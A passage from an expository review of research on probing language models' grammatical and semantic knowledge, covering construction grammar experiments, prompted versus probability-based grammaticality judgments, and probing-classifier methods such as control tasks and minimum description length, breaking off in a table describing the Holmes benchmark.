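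Results from a much larger model partly support the ordering. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once". They also paraphrased each original sentence. At each layer, they measured the extent to which sentences that were close neighbours had partners that were also close neighbours, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the nearest neighbours coincide).

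Similarity between sentences with matching syntax was above 0.7 at every layer when the last six tokens' vectors stayed separate. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly only at the last layer. So meaning emerges later than syntax in DeepSeek-V3, but syntax remains visible alongside it. Part of the early syntactic similarity may be shallow, though. Two sentences with the same sequence of word classes will have similar vectors at any layer that distinguishes nouns from verbs, even if that layer has no information about how the words combine.

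Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one kind of information and leave the other. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same syntax to get a syntactic centroid S, and then removed the part of each sentence vector X that lies along it:

X′ = X − ((X · S) / |S|²) S

They did the same for meaning, using a centroid averaged over translations into six languages. Removing the semantic centroid barely changed syntactic similarity, but removing the syntactic centroid changed semantic similarity more. Syntax and meaning are therefore partly separable, with meaning depending more on syntax than the reverse. Two smaller models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, gave similar results.

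If syntax has its own component in the hidden states, a model might also have a dedicated signal for broken rules. This would correspond to g, the variable for grammaticality in Hu and colleagues' account of sentence probability. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for such a signal in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few "features", ideally with one meaning each. They picked out the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP and set them to zero. If these features detect violations, three things should happen:

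- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable.
- Grammatical sentences hardly change.
- The effect is larger on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones.

The first prediction held in every model for at least six of BLiMP's 13 phenomena (by Hardy and Padó's count). But only one phenomenon, in GPT-2, passed all three tests with statistical significance. The features usually affected grammatical sentences too. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, zeroing the features at the layer Hardy and Padó selected raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. No feature worked across all the phenomena.

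This doesn't contradict Li and Kim, who found a direction in the hidden states that separates good sentences from bad ones. A direction can combine small contributions from many features, none of which detects violations by itself. Hardy and Padó also allow that their score may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged them with others, or that the signal may be spread over several layers, so that removing it from one would have little effect. Nobody has yet found a general detector of grammatical violations in a language model, and an unusual hidden state is weak evidence that one exists.

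### What the verb means and what the pattern means

The second study is about ditransitive sentences like "Bob cut Joe the bread", which have a subject, a verb, a recipient and a thing given. According to construction grammar, the idea of giving comes from this pattern rather than from the verb "cut". Supporters of the theory often cite "He sneezed the napkin off the table", because "sneeze" normally takes no object and it would be odd to give it a special sense for this one sentence.

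In 2000, Giulia Bencini and Adele Goldberg tested the idea on people. They asked 17 participants to sort 16 cards into four piles by overall meaning. The cards showed four verbs, each in four constructions. On average, the piles were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, adapted this test to language models. They generated 1,000 sets of 16 sentences from templates. Half of one set looks like this:

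| Construction | Meaning | With "slice" | With "cut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | S acts on O | Harry sliced the bread. | George cut the ball. |
| Ditransitive | S transfers O₂ to O₁ | Henry sliced Eric the box. | Adam cut Paul the tree. |
| Caused motion | S makes O move along a path | Sam sliced the ball onto the bed. | Bill cut the box into the water. |
| Resultative | S makes O enter a state | John sliced the book apart. | Bob cut the bread apart. |

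They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens at the second-to-last layer and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the 16 resulting vectors into four groups. Then they counted how many sentences would have to change groups for the groups to be sorted entirely by construction or entirely by verb. The count ranges from 0 to 12. It can't reach 16 because each group in a pure verb sort contains one sentence of each construction, so four sentences can stay where they are.

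The models were RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion tokens, and four smaller versions trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion. The model trained on 1 million tokens grouped sentences more by verb. The others grouped them more by construction, and this preference grew with the amount of training data. In an earlier study of Chinese speakers learning English, beginners similarly sorted sentences by verb and advanced learners by construction.

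Models also sorted more by construction than by verb in German, Italian and Spanish, but people did not always do so, and German speakers mostly sorted by verb. However, each of these languages had only one set of sentences, and human sorting is sensitive to details. Bencini and Goldberg got significantly different results in two runs that differed only in the wording of the instructions.

### Sorting by form or by meaning

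The review *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) concludes that the sorting must reflect recognition of a shared pattern, since the test sentences had no words in common. However, some sentences in the example set in Li's thesis do share words. Two of the four resultatives end in "apart", and every caused-motion sentence contains "into" or "onto". Even without this overlap, a model could group the sentences correctly by their form, without any information about giving or causing, because ditransitives contain two names and resultatives end in a word for a state.

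Consistent sorting can also mislead, because a model can sort sentences consistently by a construction that does not exist. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025), GPT-4 sorted sentences by supposed constructions with invented names, and its groupings hardly depended on the name or the example in the prompt. The 2022 study is less exposed to this problem because it compared the groups with constructions that linguists had already described.

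Li and colleagues designed a second experiment to test meaning more directly. Psychologists had found that people were quicker to recognise "gave" as an English word after seeing nonsense such as "He daxed her the norp". Li and colleagues instead combined real words at random, as in "She traded her the epicenter", because made-up words might have affected the model unpredictably. They generated 5,000 sentences for each of four constructions, with removal ("He declined it from her") in place of the transitive.

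The study paired each construction with a typical verb: "gave" for the ditransitive, "made" for the resultative, "put" for caused motion and "took" for removal. It averaged each typical verb's hidden states in ordinary text, then measured the distance from that average to the hidden state of the verb in the nonsense sentence. If RoBERTa gets the idea of transfer from the sentence pattern, "traded" in "She traded her the epicenter" should be closer to "gave" than to the other three verbs.

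For all four constructions, the matching verb was the closest. With the rarer verbs "handed", "turned", "placed" and "removed", the matching verb was always the closest or second closest. The difference between matching and non-matching verbs was statistically significant in both cases.

Two controls support the result. Every random verb was equally likely to appear in every construction, so the verbs could not identify the construction. Words like "from" might have identified it, but the ditransitive and resultative templates contain no such cues, and RoBERTa still matched them correctly. A few dimensions of the hidden states can dominate all distances between them, so the second control was to rescale every dimension, which made little difference.

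Li and colleagues could not rule out that similar neighbouring words explained why "traded" was close to "gave". A verb's hidden state also contains information about the words around it. One estimate is that 87% of uses of "give" are ditransitive, so the average state for "gave" probably includes traces of that pattern as well as the meaning of giving. They suggested asking instead whether the sentence entails that the first person after the verb received the thing, but left this to others.

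A model may infer from "Bob gave Joe the bread" that Joe received the bread by relying on "gave", on the sentence pattern or on both. An ordinary benchmark could not distinguish these cases, because the model's score would be the same in each. The study differs from Li's general description of probing because it found an apparent strength rather than a weakness. Knowledge of form alone might explain that strength.

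### Direct tests of constructional meaning

Later work suggests that much of what the smaller models had learned was form rather than meaning. In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) examined the comparative correlative, the construction used in their title. From the middle layers on, a simple probing classifier could tell real examples from look-alikes with at least 80% accuracy in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. To test meaning, they gave the models short puzzles roughly like this: "The taller you are, the faster you are. The shorter you are, the slower you are. Ann is taller than Beth. Therefore, Ann is ___ than Beth." None of the models did better than chance, even after corrections for biases towards recent words and particular names or adjectives.

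In *CxMP*, Oba and Sugawara (2026) came close to running the test that Li and colleagues had proposed. After a sentence such as "Ann bought Beth a gift", a model has to give a higher probability to "The one who received the gift is Beth" than to the same sentence ending in "Ann". Their 43,000 pairs cover nine constructions. On a sample, the majority vote of three native speakers matched the official answer 96.65% of the time.

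Models trained on 10 or 100 million words, from the BabyLM challenge, scored close to chance. In the Pythia family, accuracy on many constructions began to rise only at about 1.4 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions, while GPT-5 got most of them right, although Oba and Sugawara had to test it with prompts because they could not access its probabilities. Replacing the words with made-up ones substantially lowered the models' scores but not people's.

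In the sorting experiment, a model trained on only 10 million tokens already grouped sentences by construction, but comparable models fail when tested on who received the gift. This strongly suggests that the model in the sorting experiment was grouping sentences that look similar, although the comparison is indirect because the two experiments used different models.

How early meaning appears also depends on the test. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on "let alone" and three similar expressions. After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model should assign a higher probability to "easier" than to "harder" as a description of lifting the tiny rock. Facts about rocks in the training data could also produce this preference, so the researchers compared the result with a version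 that has "or" in place of "let alone". If "harder" has 1.0 more surprisal than "easier" in the "or" version and 1.8 more in the "let alone" version, the model passes because "let alone" increased its preference for "easier".

Even the smallest models did well on the form of these expressions. On meaning, models with fewer than about 400 million parameters were mostly at or below chance, while a few just above that size scored over 90%. The largest versions of BERT and RoBERTa are slightly below that size. Checkpoints saved during the training of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model showed that it likewise learned form long before meaning. By the end of training, it also interpreted "let alone" correctly in sentences that conflict with world knowledge, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one".

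An earlier test used sentences like "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate", which offer no obvious scale, and the model failed. Scivetti and colleagues think such sentences may have hidden real knowledge. The same concern applies to the "let alone" sentences in *CxMP*, such as "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", and may explain why Pythia models needed to be larger to do well on them. When a model fails a test of meaning, researchers should try an easier version before calling the failure a weakness.

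### Constructions that look alike

Some sentences have the same form as a common construction but a different meaning. In "He hammered the metal flat", the hammering makes the metal flat. In "I bought the apples fresh", the buying does not make the apples fresh. Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, wrote inference questions about both kinds, with 435 items on eight common constructions and 99 on the look-alikes. Without worked examples, accuracy was as follows:

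| | Common constructions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

GPT-4o, for example, answered that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts the statement that the apples were completely fresh before the purchase. Three worked examples raised its score on the common constructions to 96% but did not help with the look-alikes. Scivetti and colleagues think that models apply the meaning most often associated with a form. As in the HANS result, high accuracy on typical sentences concealed a rule that fails on others. The human figures are agreement rates among the researchers, so untrained readers might do worse. Current models may not fail in the same way.

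Models may also carry constructions from one language into another. For example, the English "I play the cello" is *Je joue du violoncelle* in French, literally "I play of the cello", and the word-for-word *Je joue le violoncelle* is wrong. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares 5,583 pairs of native and transferred patterns in seven languages, using SLOR, the score that corrects for length and word frequency. Models trained mainly on English usually preferred the native pattern in English, but were much less consistent in the other languages.

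To check whether some languages are just harder for the models, Nakai and colleagues ran a control in Japanese, comparing native Japanese sentences with literal translations of patterns from English and five other languages. The models had more trouble rejecting the English patterns than the others, which suggests that English in particular causes the interference. Bowman's warning about test sets built from a model's errors applies here to some extent, because the team prioritized patterns that one small multilingual model often got wrong. The overall failure rates may therefore exaggerate the problem, but this selection would not obviously explain why English patterns were harder to reject than German or Chinese ones. A company choosing a model to write Japanese would not learn about this bias from an English leaderboard.

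## Asking chat models whether a sentence is grammatical

Most of the probes described so far need a model's hidden states or the probabilities it assigns to given sentences. The companies behind the most widely used chat models keep the hidden states private, and often the probabilities too. Outside researchers therefore can't train a probing classifier on these models or look for the direction that separated good sentences from bad ones in Li and Kim's experiments, and if the probabilities are also private, they can't score BLiMP in the usual way. Companies can also withdraw access. Hu and Levy (2023) note in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

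Researchers can still ask a chat model whether a sentence is grammatical. This takes little technical skill and resembles how linguists question people. But to answer correctly, the model must know what "grammatical" means as well as knowing the grammar. In their paper on sentence probability, Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the structure of English perfectly well and still be unable to answer.

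### A bias towards "yes"

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were text-davinci-002 ("davinci2"), text-davinci-003 ("davinci3") and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each model judged 80 sentences ten times each. The sentences covered eight linguistic phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

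| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" overall | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69 | 51 |
| davinci3 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82 | 68 |

A model that always answered "yes" would score 50%, and davinci3 answered "yes" almost every time. Still, all three models said "yes" more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 points, so their answers were somewhat related to grammaticality.

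The models also changed their answers from one repetition to the next. Over ten repetitions, a model gave its less common answer 1.84 times on average, where the maximum is five. Counting only each model's more common answer to a sentence did not help, because it raised the share of "yes" to 85%. Eighty native speakers each judged the sentences for one phenomenon. They were far more accurate than the models on the ungrammatical sentences and became more consistent with repetition.

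Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. They expected critics to object that the models had not understood the task, and they gave two replies. The first was that a model that cannot carry out a request normally responds that it can't, and none of these did. This reply is weak, since chat models often give confident answers to questions they handle badly. The second was that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nobody could ever refute the claim that models have human-like language abilities. This has some force against people who make that claim, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know where a model fails and can add another kind of test.

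### The reply from probabilities

Hu and Levy had raised the objection about the task earlier in 2023, in response to similar studies. They compared two ways of testing the same thing. To test agreement, for example, a researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" directly after "The keys to the cabinet", as Linzen and colleagues did, or after a question asking which word is most likely to come next in that sentence. A model that answered the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

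For the six models tested, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best accuracy. In general, the less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the less its results correlated with the direct measurements. On grammar, models that beat chance did better when the prompt showed them both sentences of a pair than when they judged one at a time.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and the prompted answers as its performance, a distinction linguists apply to people. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this for language models. He argues that people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but extra time doesn't help a model, so its mistakes show its competence. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples, or room to reason before answering, can correct a model's mistakes too.

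Hu, Mahowald and colleagues then paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 assigned to them (*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, 2024). The models' accuracy was at or near 100% on everything except centre embedding (clauses nested inside other clauses), where people also did slightly worse than chance, at 47.1%. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3.

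They also questioned the answer key, which counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical even though 43% of the participants accepted it. Finally, they prompted the models again with the instruction the participants had seen, to reply C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. By then the sentences were publicly available, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

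Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected in *Reply to Hu et al* that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the original one, and that the models had compared pairs while people had judged single sentences. When they looked for a surprisal threshold that would sort single sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, the best one was right only 60% of the time for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. They also found the scoring of the prompted answers too generous; for example, the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had counted as a C.

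The lack of a probability threshold separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is weak evidence against a model's knowledge of grammar. One reason, described earlier, is that meaning also affects probability. Another, from Hu and colleagues' later paper, is that grammatical sentences have no maximum length. For any ungrammatical sentence with nonzero probability, infinitely many grammatical sentences are less probable, so even a perfect model of English would have no such threshold.

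The complaint about unequal tests is stronger. Nobody gave people and models the same pairs under the same conditions, so the evidence that the models are "human-like" is indirect. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, a 2024 paper, warns of the opposite mistake of holding models to human standards without justifying those standards. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Dentella and colleagues wanted to know whether models judge sentences as people do, and on this test davinci2 and davinci3 did not. The probabilities are better evidence of whether these two models had learned the grammar, and they suggest that the models had learned most of it.

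### One pair, two results

A researcher might test a model like davinci3 on one of Hu and Levy's pairs, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

| Measurement | "has" | "have" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | −18.2 | −22.9 | Pass: "has" is higher |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the sentence is correct | 0.92 | 0.81 | Fail: "yes" to both |

In the first row, the model assigns the correct sentence about 110 times the probability of the other. This justifies saying that the model is sensitive to agreement here and is much more likely to write "has" than "have", but not that it would point out the mistake in a student's essay.

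The second row suggests that the model will probably miss this mistake when asked about it this way. It does not show that the model hasn't learned agreement. The model gives "yes" a somewhat lower probability for the wrong sentence than for the correct one, but a user who sees only the answer cannot see this difference.

### Both methods on the same pairs

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made a much larger comparison, testing 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 sentence pairs from BLiMP and a linguistics journal. It used eight prompts and, where a prompt showed both sentences, averaged over the two orders. All the models beat chance, whether measured by probability or by prompting. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by probability, and larger ones did better by prompting.

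However, the two methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between the two methods was around 0.25. Suppose a model scores 90% by each method. By chance, the two results would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.25 means they agree on 86.5%. Of the pairs the model gets wrong when prompted, it would get only about a third wrong when judged by probability. A list of a model's weaknesses can therefore depend heavily on the method, even if the two overall scores are identical.

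Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers reflect its own probabilities in particular. If the answers drew on the model's own grammar, they should match its probabilities better than they match those of a near-copy, such as the same model trained from a different random seed. The researchers found no such advantage. The prompted answers contain information about grammar, but they don't report the model's own probabilities.

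Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, cite this study as showing that post-trained models (models with instruction tuning or similar training) keep grammatical knowledge that they fail to state. This fairly describes many of the smaller models. The largest did better when asked than when tested on their probabilities, so some of them can evidently state distinctions that their probabilities don't reflect.

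Chen and Jumelet's own results vary in the same way. They ran both methods on MultiBLiMP, the set of agreement pairs in 101 languages. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over languages, of the largest post-trained model they tested from each family.

| Model | By probability (%) | By prompt (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6 | 54.8 | 19.8 |
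| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1 | 68.7 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 | −6.2 |

By prompt, Llama 3 looks far worse than Gemma 4. By probability, it looks slightly better.

Gemma 4's negative gap arose partly because post-training lowered its probability score from 85.6% to 76.1%. After post-training, it assigned a higher probability to "Many details remains to be worked out" than to the version with "remain". The model may not have lost grammatical ability. Chen and Jumelet scored post-trained models on sentences inside a chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation, and an isolated sentence about details would be unusual there. Probability tests can therefore also place demands on a model that are unrelated to grammar. White and Arase's tuned Gemma model, which did much better by prompt than by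 probability, is another example.

In the 36 languages with the least web text, the post-trained models averaged only 62.5% when scored by probability, not far above chance, so there was little grammatical knowledge that a prompt could fail to reveal. Part of this apparent weakness came from the lack of context. Putting a short statement such as "This is a sentence in German", written in the language being tested, before each sentence raised the probability scores, most of all in low-resource languages.

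### Answers that depend on position

When a prompt offers two sentences, a model may also choose the first or second option regardless of its content. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested this by giving 19 open models 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences, asking which sentence followed the standard norm, then swapping the sentences and asking again. Ten models nearly always picked the same letter after the swap, so they chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of pairs.

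Models without instruction tuning, whatever their size, were consistent on fewer than 20% of pairs. Only four models, all instruction-tuned, passed the 60% consistency threshold that Babarytskyi and colleagues set in advance. Three of these showed no significant difference between prompting and probability. The fourth, a small Gemma 3 model, did somewhat better when tested by probability than by prompting. Among models that can do the task, a gap between the grammar a model has learned and the judgments it gives when prompted is therefore far from universal.

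Babarytskyi and colleagues dismiss the prompted scores of the inconsistent models as measures of position preference, which seems too harsh because their scoring averages over both orders. Suppose a model favours letter A by 2.0 in log-probability, and the content of the sentences adds 0.3 in favour of the correct one. The margin for the correct sentence is 2.3 when it is A and −1.7 when it is B. The average is 0.3, so the pair counts as correct, although the model picked A both times. Because a constant preference for one letter cancels out, the 84.6% scored by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with a consistency of 19% probably does reflect some grammatical information. But someone who asks such a model only once will usually get the letter it favours.

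### Newer chat models

Recent chat models do well when asked about ordinary English mistakes. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, a 2026 study of whether such models could replace language teachers, tested six of them on 39 grammar errors in 15 sentences. GPT-5 got all 39 right, and the other five, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and the much older GPT-4o, got 38. Their misses were defensible alternatives, such as "The researcher" for "A researcher". A set this small and easy cannot rank these models or reveal subtler weaknesses. Tang and Qu found one such weakness on BLiMP, where chat models usually agreed with the official answer even when people rejected it.

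In the teaching study, GPT-5 returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences when each answer was limited to 1,500 tokens, because it used up the limit on hidden reasoning. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it completed 19. A scoring program that counted empty answers as wrong would have given a very low score to a model that handled the grammar almost perfectly.

Newer models do not generally share the bias towards "yes". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in six languages. With plain yes-or-no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, the models affirmed a judgement about 22 points less often when the question named it ("Was it wrong?") than when it named the opposite ("Was it right?"). With negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?",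 the opening "yes" or "no", read by a fixed rule, conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 31% of replies, compared with 3% for plain questions. These questions were about morals, and the models may lean differently on grammar, but anyone who scores a grammar test by the first word of the reply should check whether it conflicts with the rest.

### Where the weakness lies

A wrong answer to a prompt is good evidence of a gap in the model's grammar only if the model also fails when scored by the probabilities it assigns, on items that native speakers agree about. The low scores in languages with little web text come closest to meeting this standard. If the model passes by probability but answers "yes" to everything, or keeps choosing the same letter after the options are swapped, the problem is more likely how it follows the instruction. This is probably the main reason davinci2 and davinci3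 did so badly. An answer key that many speakers reject, or a token limit that cuts off the reply, is a fault in the test.

With a closed model, researchers often cannot make the comparison with probabilities. They can still swap the order of the options, ask about both the correct and the incorrect version, and reword and repeat the question. They can also have the model write text and count the mistakes, which tests its grammar without asking it to judge sentences. If a failure persists across these checks, users should know about it, even though nobody outside the company can tell what causes it.

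Some users rely only on the answer a chat model gives when prompted, whatever its cause. A learner who asks whether "Every child have studied" is correct, and is told "yes", is not helped by the low probability the model assigns to that sentence. The same is true of an editor who proofreads with a chat model, or a researcher who uses one to check test items. A test for these users should use their wording and settings, since a score from a different prompt may not apply.

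A company that wants a model to write letters needs to know which forms the model is likely to write, rather than which ones it picks when asked. Standard Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone, so a letter to Oleh should call him "Olezhe". When Lapa, an instruction-tuned Ukrainian model, was asked to choose between standard and nonstandard sentences, it picked the standard one in 98.6% of all pairs, so it was right on at least 93% of the pairs about forms of address. Yet it gave the standard sentence the higher probability in only 58% of those pairs. A company that tested Lapa only by asking it about grammar would expect correct greetings, but its customers might still get letters addressed to "Oleh".

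## Holmes: probing classifiers gathered into a ranked benchmark

Probing classifiers use only a model's hidden states, so unlike prompts, they don't depend on how well the model follows instructions. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) collects 208 probing datasets into one benchmark and ranks 59 models on it. Holmes is a harder case for Li's distinction than BLiMP because it is a large set of interpretability experiments with a leaderboard. The meaning of a high score depends on whether it comes from the language model or from the classifier.

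### Training a probing classifier

To probe a language model, a researcher saves the frozen model's hidden states for labelled sentences, trains a classifier to predict the labels from those states, and tests it on other sentences. The most common task is predicting each word's part of speech. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection for this task, has about 950,000 labelled words for training and 45 labels, such as "singular noun".

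A linear classifier computes

p(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state. The matrix A has one row of weights per label, so Ah + b gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b. With 768 numbers per hidden state and 45 labels, A has 34,560 weights. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also learn rules a linear classifier can't express.

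### Control tasks

If a classifier labels 97% of the words correctly, the hidden states may distinguish nouns from verbs. But they also carry information about which word it is, so the classifier could instead learn word by word that "walk" is usually a verb and "dog" is a noun. In that case, the knowledge about parts of speech would be in the classifier rather than the hidden states.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a classifier can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, relabel the whole text accordingly, and train the same kind of classifier on the same hidden states. An invented example:

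| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| "work" in "They work late" | verb | adjective |
| "work" in "Their work is late" | noun | adjective |
| "late" in "They work late" | adverb | verb |
| "late" in "Their work is late" | adjective | verb |

The language model can't have learned these random labels, so the classifier must have memorised them. The difference between the two results is the classifier's selectivity:

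selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a classifier scores 97% on the real task and 92% on random labels, which gives it a selectivity of 5 points. It can memorise arbitrary labels for most words, so it may have done much of the real task by memorisation too. Another classifier that scores 97% and 71% has a selectivity of 26 points, so its 97% is much better evidence about the language model.

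Hewitt and Liang's own results were close to this. They probed ELMo, a language model from just before BERT:

| Classifier | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point in accuracy but lost most of the selectivity. It also tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, although the correct label is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined the final "-s" with the fact that the word is a name, in a way the linear classifier could not. If so, the mistake is better evidence about the MLP than about ELMo.

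Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear classifier was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language, because in them a word such as "love" is always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. Selectivity seems best understood as a check for one shortcut, memorising words.

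The right control depends on which shortcut researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from successive points in a model's written reasoning. A probe might succeed just by detecting how early a state occurs, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

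### Counting bits

A second remedy is to measure how hard the task is to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a classifier, sending n labels of K kinds takes n log₂ K bits. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, its surprisal.

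Bob doesn't start with a trained classifier, though, so the total has to include the cost of getting one. In the version called the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same classifier on all the labels so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states)

The first block has t₁ labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the classifier trained on the first i blocks. The following figures are illustrative, for 1,000 words with four possible labels:

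| Block | Bits for real labels | Bits for random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Words 1–100, no classifier yet | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 2 = 200 |
| Words 101–400 | 300 × 1.0 = 300 | 300 × 1.8 = 540 |
| Words 401–1,000 | 600 × 0.25 = 150 | 600 × 1.5 = 900 |
| Total | 650 | 1,640 |

Sending all the labels without a classifier would take 2,000 bits, so the real labels are compressed by a factor of 3.1 and the random ones by 1.2. A classifier trained on all 1,000 words might end up accurate on both sets, but it would need far more examples to learn the random one. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the classifier itself:

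L = bits for the classifier + bits for the labels, given the classifier

The two codes gave similar results.

On ELMo's lowest layer, which has no information about context, Voita and Titov's classifier was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was much longer for the random labels (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). Code length also helps with the old worry that probes do well on untrained models. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

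The two remedies can rank layers differently. For parts of speech, ELMo's first layer does better on description length (96 kilobits against 115 for the second), while the second does better on selectivity. Labels are easier to learn from the first layer, perhaps partly because words are easier to identify there, and that advantage affects the two measures differently.

### What Holmes contains

Waldis and colleagues first searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and found 274 that probed language models for linguistic phenomena. These covered 289 tasks and 161 models, but very unevenly. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, while part-of-speech tagging was the only task they had tried on more than a fifth of the models. They had almost entirely left out larger and newer models, the habit Bowman had complained about in 2021.

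Holmes runs the same tests on every model, using datasets that cover 66 phenomena in five areas. The table's example sentence, "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air", comes from Waldis and colleagues, and the number of datasets per area comes from *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026).

| Area | Datasets | What the classifier might predict | Answer |
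|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | Whether "was" agrees with its subject | correct |
| Syntax | 75 | Part of speech of "cucumber" | singular noun |
| Semantics | 67 | Role of "into the air" | direction |
| Reasoning | 19 | Whether the sentence contains a negation | no negation |
| Discourse | 28 | Place in the text's rhetorical structure | satellite (a supporting part) |

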